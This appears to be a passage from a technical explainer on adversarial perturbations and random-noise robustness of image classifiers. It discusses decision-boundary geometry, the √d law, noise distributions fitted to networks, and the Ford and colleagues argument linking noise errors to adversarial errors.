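The subspace may not need to be random. In another demonstration, the researchers allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in the photograph. This subspace had 1/228 as many dimensions as the full space, for which the law predicts a factor of about 15. The best combination changed the network's answer, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

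The agreement with the law suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat, but Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the curvature κ, which is very hard to do in high dimensions. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each containing the smallest adversarial perturbation and one random direction. In these slices, the boundary was almost straight except at corners between classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show other slices in which the boundary near a picture is strongly curved, and note that in most slices spanned by two random directions, the boundary appears far from the picture.

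Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary's curvature directly for CIFAR-10 networks. At each boundary point, they found that the boundary bends towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was much smaller within random subspaces than within subspaces made of adversarial directions.

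This would explain how the law can hold for a boundary that violates the curvature condition. The condition limits the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, but a random direction combines thousands of bends, and those towards the picture largely cancel those away from it. In ordinary networks, the boundary near a picture bent away from it on average, so a random perturbation would have to travel slightly farther than it would to reach a flat boundary. This fits the ratios just above 1 in the table, although the two papers tested different networks.

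The boundaries near an image are more complicated than a single flat surface. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest route from an image to the boundary, then for the shortest route at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. If the boundary were a single flat surface, every direction after the first would run parallel to it and never reach it. But the later searches kept finding boundary points only somewhat farther away, so other classes' boundaries or curved parts of the same one must also lie close by.

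### A model that is accurate, stable in noise and easy to attack

The √d law describes one picture at a time. Sutton and colleagues modeled a whole classification task to show that a classifier can be highly accurate and, for almost every picture, both stable under random noise and vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations.

In the simplest version, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 evenly, and the centres of the balls are a distance of 2a apart. The classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between them. Sutton and colleagues prove three bounds, where s is the length of the perturbation:

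- The classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − ½(1 − a²)^(d/2).
- The share of points that some perturbation of length s or less can push into the wrong class is at least 1 − ½(1 − (s − a)²)^(d/2), for s between a and 1 + a.
- The probability that a random perturbation, drawn evenly from a ball of radius s, makes a random point end up in the wrong class is at most (1 − (a/(1 + s))²)^(d/2), for s above a.

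With a = 0.05, the two balls overlap almost completely. The classifier would be right only about 54% of the time in three dimensions, but its error rate is below one in 10⁸⁰ in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near any slice through its center, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.05 away from it.

An adversarial perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore cause an error at almost every point. Random perturbations drawn from a ball of radius 2.5, which is 50 times the typical distance to the boundary, cause errors with a probability of at most two in ten million. In 3,072 dimensions, the classifier is still at least 98.9% accurate and at least 98.9% of points are vulnerable at length 0.1, but the upper bound on the probability of an error from random perturbations of size 2.5 is 73%, which is too loose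 to be useful.

The input gradient in this model points exactly along the normal, so a single gradient computation gives the best direction of attack. A perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary does the same to nearly all other points of the same class, so the model also reproduces universal perturbations. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to other data distributions and to bent boundaries, provided the bends are not too steep.

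The model behaves differently if typical points lie much closer to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues cut a ball in half and assign one half to each class, with no gap between them. A classifier with its boundary along the cut makes no errors on unperturbed points, but random noise of a fixed size keeps causing errors however large the dimension d becomes. For noise drawn from a ball of the same radius as the data, the error rate approaches about one in four.

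The √d law still holds for each point in the divided ball, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as does the part of the noise that points towards the boundary. Random noise therefore fails to reveal a classifier's vulnerability only if the distance to the boundary is small but does not shrink this fast.

### What 2,000 random samples reveal

For a single picture at a distance r from a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues prove that a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius s crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

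½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2)

In 3,072 dimensions, the bound is about one in ten million when the noise is ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. If s/r stays fixed, the bound falls exponentially as d grows. If s grows in proportion to √d, the bound does not fall to zero, which is consistent with the √d law.

This prediction doesn't match the paper's own experiment. By the formula, at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 pictures should fail under at least one of 2,000 noise samples ten times as long as the computed change. In the experiment, reported earlier, the figure was 41% for the median pair of classes.

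The main reason is probably that the measured distances are only upper bounds on the true ones. A flat boundary at about half the measured distance would account for the aeroplane picture's four errors in 2,000 samples. For a cat picture from the same pair of classes, noise caused 83 errors in 2,000 samples, which corresponds to a flat boundary at slightly less than a third of the measured distance. Boundaries that bend towards the picture could also contribute.

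Sutton and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on clothing pictures and traffic signs. For the median pair of classes in each of the three datasets, noise twice as long as the computed change caused errors on less than 0.4% of vulnerable test pictures. Noise five times as long caused errors on 2.6% of these pictures in CIFAR-10, 5.1% in the traffic-sign dataset and 13.4% in the clothing dataset. These results support the general claim that random noise is a poor way to find nearby errors, but they test the law much less precisely than the subspace measurements do.

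### Why the boundary is so close

The √d law relates two distances but doesn't explain why either is small. It would still hold if the nearest boundary were so far away that reaching it required changing what the picture shows, and then nobody would worry about adversarial perturbations.

The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues gives part of the answer for linear classifiers. When two classes are equally common and a linear classifier separates them without error, using a boundary through the origin, the average distance from a picture to that boundary is at most half the distance between the classes' average pictures. That limit was 0.14 for the 4s and 5s and 0.06 for the aeroplanes and cars, while the average distance from a picture to the nearest one of the other class was far larger, at 0.72 and 0.39. Pictures within a class vary so much that the two classes' averages are nearly alike,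 and an accurate linear classifier has to rely on the small differences between those averages. The corresponding limits for quadratic classifiers, 1.4 and 0.87, are too high to explain their vulnerability.

Some neural networks have decision boundaries close to their inputs even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial perturbations of length about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the picture, and that one gradient step can find them. For a linear classifier with random weights, this result follows from the same geometry as the √d law, because the weights are nearly at right angles to the picture, so the picture's score is close to zero. On ImageNet, 1/√d is about 0.26%, close to the 0.3% measured for the trained VGG networks. The match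 may be a coincidence, because the proof covers only random weights.

According to another group of theories, high-dimensional geometry makes nearby errors unavoidable for any classifier. These theories rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that fills at least half of the space. If a class covers less than half of all possible pictures, most of its pictures would then lie near its edge. But this argument only works if pictures are spread fairly evenly over the space.

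Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real pictures do not meet the condition under which theories guarantee nearby errors. They reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the content. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the input space, so the guarantee no longer applied. Adversarial perturbations nevertheless became easier to find. The paper leaves open whether this comes mainly from the interaction between geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

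## Noise distributions fitted to a particular network

Someone with access to a network can create an adversarial noise distribution by adjusting a distribution until its random samples cause the network to make as many errors as possible. Limiting only the size of the noise is too weak a constraint for this search, because the most damaging distribution within the limit can be one that produces the same perturbation every time.

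### Why a budget alone is not enough

Suppose we may choose any distribution r of perturbations within a budget ε for one picture x with correct label y. The failure rate of r is

q(r) = P over δ ~ r of (f(x + δ) ≠ y)

The failure rate of a noise distribution is the average of q(r) over its samples, where q(r) is 1 if the perturbation r causes an error and 0 otherwise. If no perturbation within the budget causes an error, every distribution limited to that budget has a failure rate of 0. If at least one does, a distribution that always returns that perturbation has a failure rate of 1. A more spread-out distribution can match this rate only if all its samples cause errors. Searching for the worst distribution is therefore the same as searching for an adversarial perturbation.

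Suppose the distribution must be the same for all pictures. Let s(δ) be the share of pictures the network gets wrong under perturbation δ. The failure rate is the average of s(δ) over the distribution, so it cannot exceed the largest s(δ). The most damaging distribution therefore always draws the perturbation with the largest s(δ), which is the best universal perturbation. For example, if three perturbations cause errors on 20%, 50% and 30% of pictures, drawing each a third of the time gives a failure rate of about 33%, while always using the second gives 50%.

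In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove both results. They also show that a network's accuracy under the worst distribution in an allowed set is at least its adversarial robustness and at most its accuracy under any one distribution from that set.

The collapse can still happen if the distribution must be continuous, so that no single perturbation has a positive probability. A network's scores change continuously with the picture, so if a wrong class scores higher than the right one at some point, it also scores higher throughout a small ball around that point. A continuous distribution confined to this ball also makes the network fail every time. To remain noise in a useful sense, the distribution needs a constraint that stops it from concentrating so tightly around the errors.

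### Independent noise in every pixel

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, require the noise to be independent between pixels. They produce it with a second, very small neural network called a generator, and adjust the generator while the classifier's weights stay fixed:

1. Draw three standard Gaussian numbers for each pixel, one per colour.
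2. Pass each pixel's three numbers through the generator, which turns them into three colour changes. It applies the same formula to every pixel and uses no information from other pixels.
3. Scale the changes so that their ℓ2 length has a fixed value after clipping the noisy picture's values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Compute the classifier's loss on the noisy picture.
5. Work backwards through the classifier and the generator to find how each of the generator's adjustable numbers affects the loss, and change them slightly to raise it.

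Repeating this over many pictures and noise samples approximately solves

maximise over φ: E over (x, y) of E over δ ~ p_φ of L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖₂ = ε

where φ stands for the generator's 983 adjustable numbers and p_φ is the distribution of its output. The generator starts out producing Gaussian noise. Without the fixed length, it could raise the loss simply by making the noise stronger.

The generator has no information about where a pixel is, so it can't learn to brighten one part of the picture and darken another. The only fixed perturbation it can produce is the same colour shift at every pixel. The collapse argument still holds for this restricted family, but the distribution could collapse only to a uniform tint, not the detailed pattern of a universal perturbation.

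Rusak and colleagues measured how damaging a type of noise is by drawing a noise sample for each ImageNet test picture and increasing its length until the classifier made an error. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median length was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for learned noise, whose distribution was fitted to the network. In a second test with four separately trained generators, the learned noise averaged 15.7. Gaussian and uniform noise therefore typically had to be about 2.4 times as long as the learned noise to cause an error.

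A linear classifier helps explain why Gaussian and uniform noise do equally well. Independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ shifts a linear score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. The generator can still improve on this by making the three colours of a pixel change together, but for a linear score this reduces the necessary noise length by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. The rest of the measured advantage must come from a uniform tint, clipping, or ResNet-50's nonlinearity.

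### How far fitted noise is from an adversarial perturbation

Rusak and colleagues also ran standard adversarial attacks on the same kind of network. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, the attacks reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%. About 45% of the pictures it had labelled correctly therefore have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 0.12, so the typical smallest perturbation is about that long.

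The attack and noise lengths can be compared only if they use the same scale. The noise lengths clearly refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, because the paper equates a length of 135 with clipped Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, which would have a length of 194 without clipping. The paper does not explicitly state the scale for the ImageNet attacks. If they worked on the network's standardised inputs, 0.12 would correspond to only about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The √d law from the previous section suggests that the attacks also used the scale from 0 to 1, since 0.12 × 388 is about 47, fairly close to the 39.0 measured for Gaussian noise.

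On that reading, Gaussian noise has to be about 325 times as long as a typical smallest adversarial perturbation, and learned noise about 135 times as long. The generator's noise is much more damaging than Gaussian noise, but it is still far less damaging than an adversarial perturbation because its pixels are independent.

The noise seems to do more damage when its pixels don't have to be independent. In another version, one layer of the generator takes in blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, so neighbouring pixels can change together. Rusak and colleagues reduced the noise length from 135 to 70 for this version to keep the classifier's training loss and accuracy similar, which suggests that the noise did about as much harm at roughly half the length.

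### Training the classifier and the generator together

The generator can also serve as a sparring partner. In adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues solve

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: E over (x, y) of E over δ ~ p_φ of L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖₂ = ε

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. They alternate between adjusting the classifier to lower the loss and adjusting the generator to raise it. In each batch of training pictures, half are unaltered, 30% receive noise from the current generator, and 20% receive noise from randomly chosen earlier versions of it. This replay of old generators keeps the classifier from losing its resistance to noise that it has already learned to withstand.

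A generator can also get stuck on a weak distribution, so Rusak and colleagues replace the generator about three times in every pass through the training data with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier. They describe this step as crucial.

The table gives the median noise length that causes an error. The last column uses four new generators trained against each finished classifier, since a classifier may resist the generator it was trained against but not a new one.

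| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Jointly with the generator | 76.0 | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Training on Gaussian noise roughly doubles the distance for both Gaussian and fitted noise, so fitted noise remains about 2.4 times as effective. Joint training raises the distance for fitted noise sixfold and reduces that ratio to 1.4, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

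The network's adversarial robustness improved much less. Its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.12 rose from 41.1% to 50.1%, so it still fails on about half of the test pictures at a perturbation length of 0.12 or less, counting those it gets wrong without any perturbation. Fitted noise now has to be about 800 times that long to fool the network on half of the pictures. A network can therefore become very resistant to the worst independent noise a generator finds and still misclassify points very close to its inputs.

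### Gaussian mixtures within a budget

Wang and colleagues allow the noise to form patterns across the picture. They model the noise on a coarse grid as a mixture of a few Gaussians, enlarge it to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation, and then squeeze every value to fit within an ℓ∞ limit. A small network sets the centre, spread and weight of each Gaussian, and it is trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct class relative to the highest-scoring wrong class.

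This objective does not reward spread, so each Gaussian could shrink towards its centre. The coarse grid and the small number of Gaussians keep the perturbation from being chosen freely for each picture.

The four versions tested differ in whether the noise may depend on the correct label, on features the classifier computes from the picture, on both, or on neither. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven Gaussians. All figures are percentages of the pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, and those for noise are averages over random samples.

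| Perturbation | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Fitted noise, same for all pictures | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Fitted noise, depends on label | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Fitted noise, depends on picture | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| Fitted noise, depends on both | 96.8 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| Projected gradient descent | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.05 |

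Fitted noise again causes more errors than fixed noise and fewer than an adversarial search. At a budget of 16/255, uniform noise causes errors in fewer than 3% of cases, and the worst fitted noise causes them in about 35%.

Noise that may depend on the picture could also ignore it, so the worst such noise must do at least as much damage as the worst noise that is the same for all pictures. In the experiment, however, accuracy was 84.2% with noise that could depend on the picture and 73.3% with noise that could not. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores. Training probably found a poor solution for the more flexible versions of the noise.

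The paper presents the score as a conservative estimate. It is more conservative than the score for uniform noise, but a better-trained distribution could lower it.

Fitted noise can still distinguish networks that ordinary noise cannot. In conference slides on the same work, Wang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial perturbations kept between 99.7% and 99.96% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise, but between 89.5% and 95.6% under fitted noise. These ranges cover results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and a small version of ImageNet.

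### Rewarding spread directly

A more direct way to prevent collapse is to reward the distribution for spreading out. Entropy, written H(r), measures how spread out a distribution is, and it falls without limit as a continuous distribution shrinks to a point. We can then maximise the average loss plus λ × H(r), where the constant λ sets the value of spread. The best distribution within the budget has a density proportional to

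e^(L(x + δ, y)/λ)

The distribution approaches uniform noise as λ grows and concentrates on the perturbations with the highest loss as λ shrinks. A perturbation with a loss of 2.4 is about 7 times as likely as one with a loss of 0.4 when λ = 1, and about 500 million times as likely when λ = 0.1.

Even such large factors can be too small in high dimensions. In the linear aeroplane example, fewer than one in 10²⁸ random sign patterns caused an error. For half of the samples to cause errors, the patterns that cause them would have to be about 10²⁸ times as likely as the others, so their loss would have to be about 64λ higher. If the difference in loss is 2, λ would have to be about 0.03. At larger values of λ, the samples would hardly ever cause an error, even though the distribution strongly favours high loss.

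Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, use an entropy term to learn a separate distribution around each training picture. These range from Gaussians to more flexible distributions that a program can sample from without a formula for their density. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, likewise train on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training picture. Both groups aim to make networks more robust to adversarial perturbations in general. Dong and colleagues argue that training against one specific attack gives unreliable protection against others.

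### Noise that leans towards an adversarial perturbation

Another approach adds randomness to an adversarial perturbation. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asks whether the perturbation lies in a broad region of errors that noise might also reach or is an isolated case.

Rossolini first tested how well plain random sampling finds errors by drawing up to 700,000 random perturbations of a fixed size for each correctly labelled picture. A picture counted as a failure if any perturbation fooled a ResNet-50. Even with 700,000 samples per picture, far fewer pictures failed than under adversarial searches, except at large perturbation sizes.

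To study the cases in between, Rossolini takes the direction v of an adversarial perturbation, as a vector of length 1, and draws

ξ = κv + z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and κ sets the strength of the bias towards v. Scaling ξ to the same norm as the adversarial perturbation gives the biased noise. With κ = 0 it is ordinary noise, and as κ grows it approaches the direction v. The directional perturbation risk is the share of such samples that cause an error, which Rossolini estimates from 256 samples per picture.

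The paper uses κ = d^(1/4), about 19.7 for ImageNet, as a reference point for mild bias. The random part z has a length of about 388, so the cosine of the angle between a sample and the adversarial direction v is about 19.7/388, or 0.05.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50. "Success" is the percentage of images on which the adversarial perturbation itself causes an error, and "risk" is the percentage of mildly biased noise samples that cause one.

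| Search that supplies v | Success, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Risk, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Success, ℓ2 2.0 | Risk, ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100.0 | 3.1 | 100.0 | 6.9 |
| Momentum, ten steps | 100.0 | 11.8 | 99.7 | 19.7 |
| One gradient sign step (ℓ∞) or gradient step (ℓ2) | 90.9 | 14.4 | 88.3 | 20.0 |
| Rossolini's noise-averaging search | 99.5 | 17.8 | 97.3 | 26.6 |

Projected gradient descent makes the network err on every picture, but noise biased towards the perturbations it finds causes an error only about 3% of the time at 8/255. Part of this gap comes from the choice of norm. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian draws is typically about 4.5 standard deviations, so scaling the noise until its largest entry reaches 8/255 leaves most entries much smaller. The noise then has an ℓ2 length of about 2.7, compared with 12.2 for a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.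 Under the ℓ2 limit the lengths match, and the noise causes an error more often, but still only 6.9% of the time.

### A search for broader error regions

Rossolini also built a search for high-risk directions. It begins by averaging the input gradient over ten random points within the budget. At each later step, it draws ten noise samples biased towards the current perturbation, with κ = 100, and averages the gradients at the resulting pictures. It then combines this average with those from earlier steps and moves the perturbation accordingly. The search therefore favours a direction that raises the loss for a group of similar perturbations rather than just one.

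At 8/255, this raised the risk on the ResNet-50 from 3.1% to 17.8% and lowered success slightly. On the transformer ViT-B, the risk rose from 1.9% to 8.2%, but success fell more, from 100% to 87.8%. Even for the directions this search finds, the network still answers correctly on most mildly biased samples.

Rossolini concludes that projected gradient descent exploits extremely narrow regions of errors. In high dimensions, a cone can have a wide angle and still contain only a tiny fraction of all directions. Noise biased towards the attack's perturbations reaches an average risk of 25% at κ = 165, where the typical angle between a sample and v is about 67 degrees. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, a random direction falls within 67 degrees of v with a probability below one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

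The low risk may also depend more on the direction of v than on the width of the error region. Biased noise crosses a nearly flat boundary most easily if v points along the shortest route to it. The gradient at the original picture points roughly that way, which would explain why a single gradient step, usually considered a weak attack, has a higher risk than 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The longer search keeps raising the loss after it has crossed the boundary, and each change of direction can take it further from the shortest route.

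### Whether fitted noise is adversarial or noise

By the criterion of Drenkow and colleagues, who reserve "non-adversarial" for alterations entirely independent of the model, fitted noise is adversarial. By the formula for corruption robustness, which averages over random samples, it looks like noise. It seems best to describe the two steps separately: somebody chooses the distribution adversarially, and chance then chooses the sample. (Semi-random noise reverses this order, because chance chooses the subspace and a search then chooses the perturbation.)

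The label "adversarial noise" also covers noise that fits the network to very different degrees. The generator of Rusak and colleagues has 983 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all pictures, while Rossolini's biased noise uses a separate direction with 150,528 entries for each picture. The generator's noise is much closer to ordinary noise, which is the most important difference between the two.

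Calling the bias "mild" can also be misleading, because an error depends mainly on movement towards the boundary, and the bias can be very large in that direction. Ordinary Gaussian noise has a component along v with a standard deviation of 1 before scaling. Setting κ to 19.7 shifts this component by 19.7 standard deviations, which ordinary noise would do by chance about once in 10⁸⁶ samples. Rossolini describes this value as well within the random regime because the shift adds almost nothing to the total length of the noise.

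The risk of 3.1% is therefore best understood as a measure of how much randomness an adversarial perturbation can tolerate and still work. It does not estimate how often a camera's noise would fool the network, because nothing makes that noise lean towards v. The error rate under camera noise could be far lower.

### What each measurement tells a safety tester

A tester who knows a camera's noise distribution should sample from it, because the network's average error rate on those samples estimates its error rate in use. Fitted noise helps when the tester knows only some properties of the noise. For example, if a sensor's noise is known to be independent between pixels but its exact distribution is unknown, the generator of Rusak and colleagues searches for the worst case with that property. Wang and colleagues intend their score for the same situation, when an assessor wants to know a network's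 minimum robustness. The result depends on the constraints placed on the noise, so the tester has to justify them, just as a tester who uses Gaussian noise has to justify the choice of σ.

Testing against the wrong kind of perturbation can change the conclusion about a network's robustness. For the ResNet-18 with a budget of 16/255, a tester could correctly report about 3% failures for uniform noise, at least 27% for the most damaging distribution in the fitted family (using the same distribution for every picture), and nearly 100% for an attacker with access to the weights.

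Adversarial searches remain necessary if someone might attack the system. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for studying the worst case because it provides the strongest security guarantee against a specified set of attacks and describes the network independently of any one attack method's strengths and weaknesses. Both reasons apply to the true worst case, but a tester normally has only the result of a particular search. Rossolini's comparison shows that searches with nearly equal success can find perturbations that differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate.

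Random sampling can miss rare failures even when nobody is attacking. If 700,000 noisy copies of a picture cause no error, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that picture is below about four in a million. But a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 700,000 in six and a half hours, so a system that runs all year could pass this test and still fail many times. Fitted noise or an adversarial search may reveal weaknesses that sampling would take too long to find.

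The network's confidence may help identify the pictures most at risk. Rossolini compared the risk for each picture with the probability the network gave its answer before any perturbation. At κ = 5, the high-risk pictures were mostly those on which the network had low confidence, and confident answers were almost always stable. At κ = 50, many confident answers failed too. A tester could therefore use low confidence to decide which pictures need more noise samples, but high confidence gives no assurance against an adversarial perturbation.

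## Are failures in noise and adversarial failures one weakness?

Ford and colleagues argue that failures in noise and adversarial failures are the same weakness, measured in two ways. Their argument has four steps:

1. Classifiers get a share of noisy pictures wrong, even when they label the original pictures correctly.
2. If the decision boundary is flat, that share determines the distance from the original picture to the nearest error. In high dimensions, this distance is far shorter than the noise.
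3. The boundaries of real networks are flat enough for the same relation to hold approximately.
4. Adversarial perturbations are therefore about as small as the errors in noise would lead us to expect, and they need no separate explanation.

The arithmetic for a flat boundary is certain, but the evidence that real networks follow it is good in some conditions and poor in others. The argument also does not explain why networks fail in noise at all.

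### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a correctly labelled picture lies at a distance r from a flat boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the picture has. A noisy copy is an error when that number exceeds r, so the error rate in noise is

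μ = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the example that Ford and colleagues use, 1% of noisy copies are errors at σ = 0.1. Since 1% of draws from the bell curve fall below −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. This is the √d law again, with the error rate now included.

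| Error rate in noise (μ) | Distance to the nearest error | Distance at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 7.94σ | 0.79 |

Even a huge reduction in the error rate moves a flat boundary only a little farther away. Going from 1% to one in a million doubles the distance. Ford and colleagues point out that with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than a distance of 5 from the image. A change of that size is hardly visible on ImageNet.

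### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were errors. They then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times σ.

Each point on the graphs is the median for a group of 50 pictures, and most points lie close to the predicted line. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial perturbations; its errors were farther away than predicted. The graphs support the formula as a rough guide, but they don't show how well it works for a single picture. The search for errors also stopped at a distance of 1, and it could have missed errors closer than the ones it found.

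Three individual pictures give a better idea of the spread:

| Picture | σ | Distance predicted | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy copies labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.7% of noisy copies wrong | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| Panda, 0.1% of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The prediction for the second picture is calculated from the formula, and the others are as published. For the first picture, the paper gives an error rate of 0.21%, which would put the error at a distance of 0.115. The published distance of 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The predictions are right to within a factor of about two, which is impressive given that the noise itself is between 2 and 31 units long.

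For the second picture, Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy versions that the network misclassified. Each lay about 2.8 from the original, but their average lay only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that vary between versions and keeps the part they share. Many of the errors therefore seem to lie across the same stretch of the decision boundary, close to the original picture.

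### Where the boundary is not flat enough

The panda also shows how the formula can fail. The distance to the poodle error was close to the formula's prediction, but the indri error described earlier is only 0.024 from the panda. If the boundary there were flat, noise with σ = 0.08 would cross it in 38% of samples. The published 0.1% counts only the copies labelled "miniature poodle", so many others may have received a different wrong label. If they did not, the boundary near the indri error must bend away from the panda. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries bend this way, on average, in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

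An adversarially trained MNIST network is a clearer exception to the pattern. Mądry and colleagues trained it to withstand small changes to every pixel, and it does. But Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2% in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 27.5% with pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network only on digits whose shapes had small random distortions.

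Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can learn to treat every value below some threshold as black and every value above it as white. A change that leaves each pixel on its own side of the threshold then has no effect. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can push some pixels across. If the threshold were 0.5, noise with σ = 0.3 would do this to about 5% of the black pixels, or up to 37 per digit. Thresholding is very far from linear, so Ford and colleagues treat this network as a special case. It still shows that a network can gain adversarial robustness while losing noise robustness.

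The network that Rusak and colleagues trained jointly with a noise generator deviates in the opposite direction. It tolerates Gaussian noise 3.5 times as large as an ordinary network can, but its adversarial robustness improved far less than a flat boundary would imply. The formula may work better for noise just strong enough to cause occasional errors, as in the tests by Ford and colleagues, than for noise this strong.

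### A theorem about noisy pictures

Ford and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't need a flat boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975. The oldest isoperimetric problem asks which shape encloses a given area with the shortest fence, and the answer is a circle. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in a set. Suppose we take a set E with probability μ and add every point within a distance s of it. The theorem gives the smallest probability that the enlarged set can have:

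P(a noisy copy lies within s of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + s/σ)

Equality holds when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape with the same probability has at least as many noisy copies near it.

If E is the error set, the right-hand side reaches one half at s = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. This holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. To move errors farther than this from typical noisy pictures, a classifier must make fewer errors in noise.

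The theorem bounds the distance from noisy pictures to errors, but not the distance from the clean picture, which is what most work on adversarial robustness studies. Suppose a classifier's errors are all the points more than 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length that stays close to 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 only about 1% of the time, so about 1% of the noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy lies only about 0.17 from the nearest error, as the theorem requires. The clean picture lies 5.71 away, about 25 times as far as it would with a flat boundary and the same error rate.

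No known image classifier has an error set like this, but only measurements can rule one out, so the argument about clean pictures still depends on the boundary being nearly flat. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) seem to overlook this when they use the theorem to explain why a search around clean pictures is so much more effective than noise of the same length. The flat-boundary formula would be a better basis for that explanation.

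Ford and colleagues compared the same five networks with the theoretical limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for the error nearest to each copy. The median distances they found were close to the limit. The true distances may be somewhat shorter, because the search only finds upper bounds.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses an isoperimetric inequality to prove a result about adversarial examples for a fixed clean input, treating the network as random instead of the picture. Like the earlier result on convolutional networks with random weights, the proof does not cover trained networks.

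### Ordinary test errors and adversarial errors

A bolder version of the argument starts from errors on unaltered pictures rather than errors in noise. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a theorem for artificial data that lie on a high-dimensional sphere. For any model, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. At a given error rate, that distance is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In the paper's experiments, error rate and distance were related in nearly the same way for a network with 29 million parameters as for a much simpler one.

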